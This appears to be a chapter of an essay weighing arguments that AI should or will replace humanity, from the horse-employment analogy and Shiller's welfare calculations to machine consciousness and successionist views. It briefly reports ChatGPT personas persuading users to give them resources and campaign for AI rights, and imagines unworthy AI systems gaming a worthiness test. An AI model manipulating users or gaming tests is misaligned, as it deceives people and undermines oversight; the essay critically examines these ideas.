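The American horse population grew through decades of mechanisation before it collapsed. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) reports that the number of horses and mules in the United States increased sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, while railways were replacing stagecoaches. Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), a Department of Agriculture report, puts the number at almost 26 million in 1920, close to the all-time peak, and under 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of about 87%. Numbers seem to have bottomed out at around 3 million. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*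 puts the low point in the 1970s and describes a slow recovery since.

The forum essay *Learning more from horse employment history* explains why earlier inventions had not reduced the demand for horses. After the railway between Liverpool and Manchester opened in 1830, the number of daily coaches on the route fell from 29 to one within about three years. But trains carried many more people and goods, which horses had to move to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

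The internal combustion engine replaced horses in nearly all their jobs, but it took decades. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* describes early models that weighed over ten tons and were useless for cultivating a field of growing corn. In 1915, a tractor company assured farmers in a sales booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs. A lighter, more versatile tractor went on sale in the mid-1920s, and rubber tyres followed in the 1930s. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

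### Leontief's comparison and Lowenstein's

The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses several times from the 1960s onwards. In a passage reprinted on the website Fabius Maximus (2015), he argues that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, so human labour will become less important, as horses' labour did. Accepting lower pay would only delay this. The New York Times column *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) says that smaller rations of oats might have slowed the spread of tractors but would not have stopped it.

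The prediction has not come true yet. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and has mostly stayed well below that since. But the record for horses looked even better in 1900, before motor vehicles replaced them. The human record shows that no machine has yet been a general substitute for human workers, and whether AI will become one is the point in dispute.

The historian Matthew Lowenstein applies the comparison to superintelligence in a working paper for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. His argument is based on opportunity cost, the value of what one gives up by using a resource in a particular way. Horses and mules ate more than a fifth of the food they helped to grow, according to White. Once tractors could do the work, the land used to grow oats could have fed people or earned money instead. Many people were fond of horses, but not enough to give up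 that much land for ever. Lowenstein expects an AI with goals of its own to face the same choice about the land and energy that people use, even if it has nothing against them. He doubts that trade or competition between AI systems would save people, since a farmer who kept idle horses had higher costs than neighbours who did not.

This argument is stronger than the claim that wages will fall, because it explains why people may not earn enough to live on even if goods become cheap. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, yet horses still cost more than they earned, partly because they also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time. But in the discussion below the essay on horse employment, its author grants that AI might lower the cost of living much more broadly than tractors lowered the cost of keeping a horse. People can also learn new trades and work with better tools,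 whereas a horse in 1950 could pull about as much as a horse in 1910. Technology that makes people more productive could keep them worth employing if it improves fast enough, but not if it improves by 1 or 2% a year while full automation improves by 10%.

Lowenstein's argument also assumes that the AI systems, or people indifferent to everyone else, decide how to use the land. Horses never had any control over how land was used.

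### What people have that horses lacked

Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and, if all else fails, revolt. They write that Leontief missed important differences of this kind. That is a little unfair, because Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, had already observed that people can reason and vote, and he proposed a shorter working week and public support for family incomes. The New York Times column quotes him as suggesting that horses with a vote might have won "the necessary appropriation from Congress".

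People can also vote to give themselves a share of ownership. Alaskans voted two to one to set up a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue, and in 2014 it paid each eligible resident $1,884. A similar fund could give everyone a share in AI companies. That would be a large change, since Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite estimates that the poorer half of any society generally owns about 5% of its wealth or less, and that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014.

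People could lose all three protections if AI took over the work of courts, officials and soldiers, as in the gradual scenarios described earlier. The vote is probably the most useful while people still have the other two, because they can use it to spread ownership and limit what governments may automate.

Horses also had no control over their own breeding. Their numbers fell mainly because farmers stopped replacing them. Horses live for about 25 years, so their population can shrink by 87% in four decades with very little killing. According to Csorba's figures, federally inspected plants slaughtered 19,000 horses and mules in 1940, equal to only 6% of that year's decline. The proportion later rose, reaching 49% in 1956.

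The clearest difference between the two cases is that no owner decides how many children people have. Governments have sometimes interfered by force, as China did under its one-child policy, and a government of machines could do the same. Births could also fall without force. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the one before, and after three generations births would be down by 87%, the same proportion as the American horses. Many countries already have too few births to maintain their populations, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Machines that raised the cost of living or provided very good company could lower birth rates further, and people might still regard each decision about having children as entirely their own.

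### Which form of replacement each case supports

The Neanderthals are a precedent for transformation to the extent that modern humans absorbed them, and for extinction without deliberate extermination to the extent that modern humans outcompeted them. They are not a precedent for disempowerment, because there is no evidence that they survived for long under modern human control.

The analogy with gorillas supports the idea that advanced AI could disempower humanity. It has no bearing on transformation, and it offers little support for extinction, since gorillas still exist and some humans want to keep them.

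Horses are a precedent for losing an economic role and then being greatly reduced in number by owners who often liked them. The comparison doesn't cover the loss of political power, which horses never had, or extinction. The remaining horses mostly race, carry riders or keep people company, and their numbers depend on how many horses people want.

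## The argument that replacement would make the world better

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that if artificial beings could live far better lives than humans on the same resources, people should willingly step aside and let them have those resources.

### Shiller's premises

The argument has four premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and the capacity for friendship.
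2. They will be able to leave out the traits that make human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Resources are finite, and artificial beings could turn them into well-being more efficiently than humans do.

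Shiller takes the first two for granted, though he offers some support for the second. He observes that evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy, so other intelligent beings need not share our faults. This suggests that a kinder and healthier mind is possible, but not that anyone could reliably build one. Developers train AI systems rather than choosing their traits one by one, and training still produces behaviour they don't want. Anyone who could make beings as wise and caring as the ones Shiller describes would have largely solved the alignment problem.

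He calls the third premise the Future Beneficence Principle and defends it by comparing it with a duty not to harm. Suppose a society adopts a policy of burning coal for profit and leaves behind a much hotter world. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after two centuries everyone alive may owe their existence to it. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to name anyone the policy made worse off, which is known as the non-identity problem. Most people still think the policy would be wrong.

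Shiller infers that we have a duty to avoid making the future worse even when our choices change who will exist, and he sees no good reason why a duty to make the future better should be different. The usual distinction between lowering someone's well-being and failing to raise it doesn't apply in these cases, because no particular person's well-being goes up or down. The choice is between a worse-off population and a better-off one. He adds that most policies have some bad effects in the far future, so a ban on harm that gave no weight to benefits would forbid nearly all of them.

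One could accept all this and still doubt that a duty to leave a good world to whoever comes next includes a duty to choose what kind of being comes next. Shiller supports this second duty by analogy with the philosopher Julian Savulescu's Principle of Procreative Beneficence, according to which parents should select, from the children they could have, the one with the best expected life. Shiller thinks it makes no moral difference if that child is silicon. But many people reject Savulescu's principle even for ordinary children, and they have no reason to accept it for artificial ones.

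The conclusion is milder than the phrase "engineer the extinction of the human race" suggests. Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing to do, and he leaves open whether it would be wrong for humanity to carry on. He does not want anyone to force replacement on people who object or bar them from having natural children, and he rules out suicide. Humans would die out by having artificial children in place of biological ones, or by having fewer children in each generation, and the last of them would have their artificial descendants for company.

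These limits make extinction unlikely, since one community that kept having children could prevent it. Shiller could accept this, because he allows for a small human population.

### The objections he considers

Shiller answers three objections. One is that imperfection makes life better, because an achievement means little if nobody could have failed. He agrees that some obstacles are good for us, but thinks it very unlikely that evolution gave humans exactly the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that they will value solvency more later. If artificial beings would benefit from mortality or disappointment in love, their designers could include these.

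Another objection is that medicine could improve human beings instead. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting from scratch, since our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair. Even perfected humans would need food and space, so the same resources would support fewer humans than AIs.

He also considers the idea that humans are worth keeping for the sake of diversity, like gorillas or blue whales. He replies that artificial beings could differ from one another much more than people do, and that humans have destroyed much natural diversity. He doubts that it would be fair to create beings with worse lives just to add variety. He adds that if the species does have this kind of value, a token number of people in small communities would preserve it.

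Shiller notes that readers may treat his argument as a reductio, rejecting one of its assumptions because the conclusion is so hard to accept. He suggests three possible objections: people may be unable to create artificial minds or to know that they have done so; something about humans may be irreplaceable; or the present generation may owe little to future ones. He finds doubt about artificial minds very reasonable, but warns that better science could remove it without answering the moral question. In a footnote he says that the stronger thesis that people should also eradicate all animal life on Earth is about as plausible as his own, which some readers may take as further reason to reject an assumption.

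### A worked example

Suppose the world has 1,000 units of resources. Each human needs 10 units and has a welfare of 50, while each artificial being needs 2 units and has a welfare of 80.

| | Humans only | Artificial beings only |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 | 500 |
| Welfare of each | 50 | 80 |
| Total welfare | 5,000 | 40,000 |

On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, replacement is eight times as good as continuing with humans. Even if medicine raised every human's welfare to 80, the human total would be 8,000, a fifth of the artificial one. Most of the difference arises because each artificial being uses fewer resources than a human.

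The average view ranks outcomes by welfare per head, so it also favours replacement, by 80 to 50. Neither efficiency nor population size matters on this view, so a world with a single artificial being at 80 would be better than a world of 100 humans at 50. This is one reason few philosophers accept it.

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Not creating the 500 artificial beings is worse for none of them, because they would never exist. Suppose each of the 100 living people would lose 2 units of welfare by having no children, for a total loss of 200. The total view weighs that loss against a gain of 35,000, but a person-affecting view counts only the loss, so it opposes replacement.

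Many people who think this way also accept an asymmetry, on which the fact that a being would be happy is no reason to create it, but the fact that it would be miserable is a reason not to. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, defends the asymmetry against arguments by the philosopher Jeff McMahan. If the asymmetry holds, the welfare of artificial beings could count against creating them but never in favour. In the coal example, however, person-affecting views do not easily explain what is wrong with ruining the climate for people who would not otherwise have existed.

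The total view supports creating artificial beings much more strongly than it supports getting rid of humans. Keeping ten humans on 100 units would reduce total welfare from 40,000 to 36,500, or by about 9%. The percentage loss would be smaller if artificial beings could live where people can't. If they used the original 1,000 units and another 99,000 on other planets, total welfare would be 4,000,000. Leaving the original 1,000 units to humans would lower that by 35,000, less than 1%. Replacing humans would still be better on a strict total view, but the extra 35,000 is a weak reason to end a species, and anyone who gave even slight weight to anything besides total welfare could reasonably decline to do so.

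### Betting on machine consciousness

The figure of 80 assumes that the artificial beings are conscious. If they have no experiences, it is doubtful that anything is good or bad for them, and their total welfare would presumably be zero. Let *p* be the probability that they are conscious. Replacement then has an expected total of 40,000 × *p*, while the humans have 5,000 for certain, so the total view favours replacement if

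*p* > 5,000 / 40,000 = 12.5%.

On the average view, the threshold is 50/80, or 62.5%, if a world with no conscious beings counts as zero.

If the probability that the machines are conscious is 20%, the expected total from replacement is 8,000, so replacement is still better on the total view. But there is then a four in five chance that nobody will be left to experience anything, even if machines go on running factories and perhaps writing novels. Giving half the resources to humans and half to machines would guarantee that some humans survive, but its expected total is 2,500 + 4,000 = 6,500, so the total view ranks it below full replacement.

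The bet looks stranger if the machines are more efficient. If each machine needed 0.002 units instead of 2, the threshold would fall to one in 8,000.

Part of the trouble is that the example forces an immediate choice. Suppose the totals describe one century, the future lasts 100 centuries, and *p* is 20%. Replacing humans now has an expected value of 100 × 8,000 = 800,000. If people wait a century and learn whether the machines are conscious, they can replace themselves only if the answer is yes. The expected value is then

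5,000 + 99 × (0.2 × 40,000 + 0.8 × 5,000) = 1,193,000.

Even on the total view, then, it is better to wait as long as there is a good chance of resolving the doubt, because replacement would be hard to reverse and a delay would lose little value if the future is long. This argument for waiting fails if nobody can ever resolve the doubt, and Shiller considers that form of doubt especially reasonable.

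The calculation also assumes that conscious machines would be happy. Suppose there is a one in five chance that their welfare would be −80 instead. With *p* at 20%, the expected total from replacement falls from 8,000 to 0.2 × (0.8 × 40,000 − 0.2 × 40,000) = 4,800, which is less than the humans would have.

Whether all this discredits the bet or the total view depends on why someone objects. Someone who would accept replacement if the machines were certain to be conscious and happy is objecting to the risk. They can still use the total view to judge which outcomes are better, while rejecting the rule that one should always maximise the expected total, however small the chance of success. Someone who would still refuse disagrees with the total view itself, and no evidence about consciousness will settle that disagreement. The one-in-8,000 case seems to me to count mainly against the rule about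 expected totals, because that rule would justify risking the whole future on almost any speculation.

### Evidence about consciousness in AI systems

The most systematic estimates so far concern language models, which may be quite unlike the beings Shiller has in mind. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined 13 perspectives on consciousness, ranging from neuroscientific theories to the idea that conscious beings resemble people. They asked experts how likely leading language models from 2024 were to have each of about 200 relevant properties, such as internal representations of themselves. Starting from a one-in-six probability of consciousness for every system, the Digital Consciousness Model gave 8% for the language models, 49% for chickens, 85% for humans and 0.6% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

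Eight per cent is below the 12.5% threshold, but Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that the language models have an 8% chance of being conscious. They chose a starting probability of one in six because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. They put more trust in the direction and strength of the evidence, which was a little over twice as likely if the models were not conscious as if they were. Someone who started at 50% should end up at roughly 30%, and anyone who started above about 25% would still be over the threshold. Reasonable people could therefore accept the same evidence and still disagree about the bet.

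The choice of theory matters at least as much. The result for language models was 57% on a perspective that emphasises cognitive complexity and 2% on one that emphasises similarity to living things. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) trace much of the disagreement to the level at which a system has to resemble a conscious one. Some theories require only the right behaviour or computations, while others require a particular physical structure, a living body or a body engaged with its environment. Chandaria and colleagues give illustrative assessments of current language models that run from below 1% to roughly 80%. They stress that this spread shows how much the assessments depend on assumptions and is not an empirical estimate.

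In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found something like a "global workspace" in its language model Claude. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that the rest of the brain can use. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* describes a test in which researchers asked Claude to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model printed only the numbers, but words such as "countdown", "half way" and "consciousness" appeared in its internal processing.

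Anthropic took these experiments as evidence about access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term for the availability of information for reasoning and report. It said they did not show that Claude can have experiences. The welfare calculation depends on phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience such as pain feels like. A global workspace is evidence of phenomenal consciousness only if global workspace theory is right about what produces experience, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks biological traits may be necessary.

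Berg (2025), in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today*, argues that we can no longer reasonably dismiss the possibility that the most advanced AI systems are conscious. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, though they do not dismiss artificial consciousness in general. Pope Leo XIV went further, writing in a 2026 encyclical that AIs "do not undergo experiences". The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness!* criticises him for also denying that AIs understand anything, and argues that one can accept that they are intelligent and still deny that they are conscious. Intelligence without consciousness would be the worst case for replacement, because machines could then be capable enough to take humanity's place but unable to benefit from it.

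These assessments could change as AI develops. Chandaria and colleagues note that many proposed signs of consciousness overlap with features that general intelligence seems to need, so on some theories more capable systems will be stronger candidates for consciousness. Hoel and Aguirre recommend that developers build AI with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If they succeeded, the total view would give no reason to prefer those machines to humans.

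### Whether the same reasoning would permit killing

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) raises a problem for anyone who supports replacement on the total view. He mainly discusses negative utilitarianism, the theory that people should only minimise suffering. Critics say this theory would require someone to kill everyone painlessly if they could, because the dead don't suffer. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has a similar implication. Under that theory, an act is right if no available alternative would produce a greater sum of well-being, so it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings if that produced the greatest sum.

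In one of his cases, somebody can kill all the humans on Earth and replace them with genetically modified beings or sentient machines, which would make the future sum of well-being slightly greater. In another, the world is already a paradise with no suffering, and replacing everyone would again increase total well-being only slightly. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killer would be acting rightly in both cases. The paradise case rules out the idea that humans deserve to be replaced because they are cruel or miserable.

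On the earlier figures, the method of replacement matters little to the total. Suppose people replace themselves gradually, so that this generation has a welfare of 5,000 and the next, artificial one has 40,000. If someone instead killed everybody now and filled the world with artificial beings at once, both generations would have 40,000, and the total would be 35,000 higher. Even if the killing caused suffering equal to 10,000, the total would still be 25,000 higher than under gradual replacement.

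Utilitarians have several replies. One is to present replacement as attractive, as the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö does when he imagines a starry sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual replacement in mind, but thinks someone could use the vision to argue that killing and replacing everyone would not be so terrible. Knutsson himself does not think that creating happier beings is a good enough reason to kill.

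A more practical reply is that killing everyone would almost never produce the best result, because the attempt might fail, it would provoke resistance, and an AI system built for the purpose might create vast suffering instead. Knutsson agrees that a careful and peaceful approach would plausibly be better by utilitarian standards. But he thinks someone could one day be confident enough in an AI system for killing to be the better choice by those standards, and that AI makes killing and replacing everyone more feasible than people tend to assume.

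Utilitarians can also say that good people should develop a firm disposition never to kill, because people who calculate case by case make terrible mistakes. Knutsson answers that the killing would still be right according to utilitarianism, even if someone with that disposition would refuse to do it.

Shiller's view is more restrictive than strict utilitarianism, because his principle applies only when the cost to the present generation is comparatively low, and he rejects force outright. But if "comparatively" means in relation to the benefit, a large enough benefit could make even eight billion deaths a comparatively low cost. His rejection of force therefore needs another justification, most naturally a right not to be killed for the sake of a better world. If people have such a right, showing that replacement would produce more welfare doesn't settle whether they ought to accept it.

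### Heirs for an uninhabitable Earth

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça defend a much weaker proposal. They suggest that people could prepare AI successors in case Earth becomes completely uninhabitable for humans and other carbon-based life. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), they explain that people would train AI systems to have human knowledge and some of the better human dispositions, with less of our selfishness and aggression, and would not upload anyone's mind.

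This proposal takes nothing from anybody. If the humans are gone anyway, the 5,000 drops out of the comparison, and any chance of happy, conscious successors is better than none. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Erler describes the proposal as an insurance policy and agrees that it would be irresponsible never to think about the worst case. But he worries that adopting it would mean accepting extinction too quickly and using up effort that could go into preventing it.

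Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 1%, and a fixed budget could either halve it or prepare successors with a 20% chance of being conscious. Halving the risk saves an expected 0.005 × 5,000 = 25. If conscious successors would be worth as much as the humans, preparing them adds 0.01 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 10, so prevention is the better use of the money. If they would be worth 40,000, preparing them adds 80, making preparation the better use. Erler's objection is therefore strong only if the successors would not be worth far more than humans, but Lavazza and Vilaça themselves regard extinction as a tragedy and do not promise an ideal society afterwards.

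Replacement would also be least reliable as insurance against AI itself. A hostile superintelligence might want the successors' computing power, and Erler points out that a friendly AI able to protect the successors should have been able to save the humans too.

Lavazza and Vilaça think the heirs they propose could be worth creating even without consciousness. The philosopher Walter Glannon asked whether such beings could have value. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that the heirs could bear witness to what people did. The heirs might also find a way to make machines conscious, or recreate the natural processes that led to conscious life. These values would be instrumental, so they depend on something else being valuable, and the value of trying to bring about consciousness also depends on the heirs succeeding.

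Some philosophers think knowledge, achievement and satisfied desires are good for a being whether or not it experiences anything. Erler tests this by asking how many people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything, even if they became superb pianists or finished an ambitious novel. He expects few would. He thinks the case for creating heirs would be much stronger if they were conscious, and stronger still if the people they replaced could somehow survive in them.

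Glannon also doubts that machine learning would produce successors much better than us, because it would start from human concepts. Lavazza and Vilaça concede that there is no guarantee it would, and add that human standards would not apply to successors who were entirely different from us. This is a problem for Shiller's argument too, because a welfare of 80 is better than one of 50 only if both are on the same scale, and that would be harder to know the less the artificial beings resembled people.

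## AI as humanity's heir, and the charge of speciesism

Shiller asks people to step aside willingly because their artificial successors would live better lives. Other successionists believe AI is entitled to the future whether or not people consent. Some say that AI systems are humanity's children, some that evolution leads toward greater intelligence, and some that a good enough successor would deserve to take over.

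### Whether AI systems are our children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea of AI as humanity's heir its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to work for people for a time and then, like human children, to seek their own fortunes while their aged parents "silently fade away". He thought little would have to be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked in the title of a 1994 *Scientific American* article whether robots would inherit the Earth. He answered yes, but added that "they will be our children".

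Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession to AI rather than resist it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) quotes him as saying that parents guide and teach their children, who ultimately become their own beings, and that AI will be no different.

The argument has two premises:

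1. Parents should let their children inherit the world.
2. AI systems are humanity's children, because people made them and trained them on human culture.

The second premise relies on a loose comparison between AI systems and children. A model trained on the writing of millions of people is not the child of each of them. Still, the comparison has some merit, because AI systems that carried on human languages, science and jokes would preserve much more of our way of life than living people preserve of the Neanderthals'.

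The first premise fails even if AI systems are our children in this sense. Children usually inherit when their parents die or choose to give them something earlier. A son who moves his healthy mother out of her house because he could make better use of it has not inherited it. Kulveit points out that most people want their human children to inherit the future, and that successionism would disinherit them. Even if an AI system counted as another child, it would be entitled to a share at most.

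Minsky avoids some of this difficulty because he was largely describing people who gradually replace parts of their own bodies and brains, so his robots would be continuations of particular people.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that it is up to us whether to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. This is reasonable as a claim about pride, but if people are free to choose whether to see AIs as kin, that kinship can't oblige them to hand anything over.

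### Whether evolution gives AI a claim

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, Verdon claims that matter rearranges itself to capture free energy, the energy available to do work, and turn it into entropy. He concludes that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter is better at this, and that people should speed the process up. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes him as saying that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

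The British philosopher Nick Land reached a similar conclusion in the 1990s without appealing to physics. He described capitalism as an artificial intelligence assembling itself out of human resources, and wrote in *Meltdown* (1994) that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He later rejected the orthogonality thesis, arguing that the drive to become more intelligent is not a means to some other goal, because every final goal in nature began as a useful means that outgrew its purpose.

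Land mostly seems to think resistance is pointless, whereas Verdon thinks people should help. Verdon's argument therefore needs two premises: that nature tends towards greater intelligence, and that people ought to promote whatever nature tends towards.

Entropy is a poor measure of intelligence. When heat *Q* passes into surroundings at absolute temperature *T*, their entropy rises by *Q*/*T*, whatever produced the heat. Suppose an oil field burns off gas in a flare, while a data centre burns the same amount of gas to run an AI system. Nearly all the energy ends up as heat in both cases, so both produce about the same amount of entropy. Verdon could reply that intelligent machines would eventually capture far more energy than any flare, but by this measure, machines that used that energy to run electric heaters across whole planets would be as good as machines that used it to write symphonies.

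Natural selection has no built-in direction towards intelligence or complexity. It favours whatever reproduces, and bacteria have reproduced without brains for over three billion years. Tapeworms descend from animals that had a gut, which they lost because they could live without one.

Even a real trend would not create a duty to help it along. People tend to fall ill as they age, but that does not make it wrong for doctors to treat them. People also have no need to assist the universe if the laws of physics guarantee the result. If the result is not guaranteed, they can choose whether to help, and they need a reason to do so besides the trend.

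Another argument is that succession is inevitable. In the Patel interview, Sutton reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Each step of this forecast is open to the doubts raised earlier about the takeover argument. Even if the forecast is right and people can't prevent succession forever, that doesn't make succession good, and people are still free to delay it.

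### Whether a worthy successor would deserve the future

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, thinks only a "worthy successor" should take over. He describes this as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly prefer it, rather than humanity, to determine the future of life. His two main criteria are that the successor be conscious and that it be able to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value, a capacity he calls "potentia". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes the word to mean something like the spark of life.

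At a symposium in New York, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and experience forms of bliss that people can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? His view is much more careful than Verdon's. He thinks a machine with no inner life couldn't carry the flame, however powerful it was, and he has said that, if anything, he wants AI development to slow down so that it goes in the right direction.

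His argument assumes that the future should go to whoever would make the best of it. People don't generally accept that rule. A kinder and wealthier couple would have no claim to your daughter even if they could give her a better childhood, and a better violinist has no right to your violin. Merit creates a claim mainly when a position is open and there is a rule for filling it, as when an orchestra holds auditions.

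Faggella could answer that control over the future is more like a public office than a violin, and that offices should go to the people who would fill them best. That comparison suits his argument better, but even the most able candidate for mayor has to win the election. Once elected, she is supposed to govern for the residents' benefit, and she would exceed her powers if she replaced them with residents she considered more valuable.

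Somebody would also have to decide whether a particular AI was worthy. People could judge it only by standards they understood, such as kindness or creativity, but Faggella values the successor partly for goods beyond human understanding, which nobody could check. The AI could judge itself, but its judgment would not be independent. And because Faggella's definition refers to what "you" would gladly prefer, the same AI might count as worthy for one person but not for another.

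A persuasive AI would be harder to judge. Kulveit notes that some personas of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model have already persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, though the personas had probably not made much progress in moral philosophy. An AI's success in convincing people that it is worthy would therefore be weak evidence that it is.

If worthy systems were rare, most of the systems that passed even a fairly accurate test could be unworthy. Suppose that 1 in 100 advanced AI systems would be a worthy successor, and that a test passes 95% of the worthy ones and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 systems, 95 of the 100 worthy ones would pass, but so would 495 of the 9,900 others. Of the 590 systems that passed, only 95, or about 16%, would be worthy. That share would be lower if unworthy systems learned to imitate the right answers, because more of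 them would pass.

None of this rules out the possibility that some future handover would be good. Kulveit accuses successionists of defending that modest claim when challenged, then acting as if the kinds of succession likely to happen by default were good too.

### How widely people hold the view

The charge that opposing AI succession is "speciesist" became famous through a quarrel between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. By most accounts they argued at a party in 2015. Page thought people should let digital minds take over, and called Musk a speciesist for objecting. The story comes from Musk and others who were present, such as the physicist Max Tegmark, so Page's side is second-hand.

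Faggella's symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 is better documented. Vox found people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said he would accept human extinction because he thought machines trained on human writing would preserve the human spirit.

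That conversation shows that some people in the industry hold the most extreme form of the view. It doesn't show how many, because Faggella had invited people to discuss this idea, and some of them preferred merging with machines to being replaced by them. Vox also cites several investors and executives who have praised or joked about e/acc, but people can be enthusiastic about fast progress without wanting AI to replace humanity. One of them, Marc Andreessen, says in his manifesto that people will always be "the masters of technology", which is nearly the opposite of successionism.

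Other observers disagree about how common the view is. The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier has said that he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity, some of whom consider it unethical to have human babies. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes three weeks of conversations in San Francisco. She overheard people say that human extinction would be acceptable if something better followed, but did not find this view popular. These are impressions, and a proper estimate would need a survey of people not selected for their interest in the subject.

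She more often met a different attitude, which its critics call "handoverism". On this view, humanity should survive but entrust its future to a benevolent AI. This would still be a form of replacement, because humanity would be disempowered. The usual argument for it is that the AI would decide more wisely, which doesn't require believing that humans matter less.

Several heads of AI companies have publicly rejected a handover. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that some Anthropic employees favoured giving authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to attribute such a view to him. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quoted him as writing that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy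 or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security".

### Musk's "biological bootloader"

On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup, after which the operating system takes over. Musk had used the metaphor with the opposite emphasis in 2014, when he tweeted that he hoped we are "not just" the bootloader for digital superintelligence. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Davis on the metaphor, opens with that tweet.

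Many readers concluded that Musk now agreed with Page. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI took the post to mean that people were building a successor species. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) also interpreted it as successionism. Mother Jones asked xAI whether this was now company policy, but the company did not immediately respond. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) interpreted the post more mildly, saying Musk had recast his old warning but was still drawing attention to the risks of AI.

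Musk doesn't say in the post what should happen to people. It is consistent with either a human colony on Mars with superintelligent machines or an empty Earth. His other remarks suggest that he expects humans to be disempowered and hopes it will be gentle. According to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial*, he said later in October that people could hardly stay in control if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence, so he hoped that AI would be nice to us. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports that, in an interview published in December, he suggested humans might serve as a safeguard against a hostile superintelligence. This suggests that he doesn't want humans gone.

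Still, predicting a loss of control is different from calling the result a great success. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger thezvi had already concluded in February that Musk was not very concerned about human survival as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. At most, the evidence shows that Musk would consider some futures without human control good. It doesn't show that he wants people to die out.

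### Whether "successionism" is the right word

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) thinks the debate over the word “successionism” lets many people avoid criticism they deserve. The paper distinguishes people who would build separate machines to displace us from people who want to become posthuman themselves, by enhancement or uploading. People in the second group often sincerely reject successionism, but if everyone followed their programme, *Homo sapiens* would still go extinct.

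When the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel in 2025 whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes. He then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, observes that Thiel does not appear to favour replacing people with separate AIs, and would rather keep a transformed body than become a computer program. Asking only whether he is an AI successionist would therefore miss most of what he wants.

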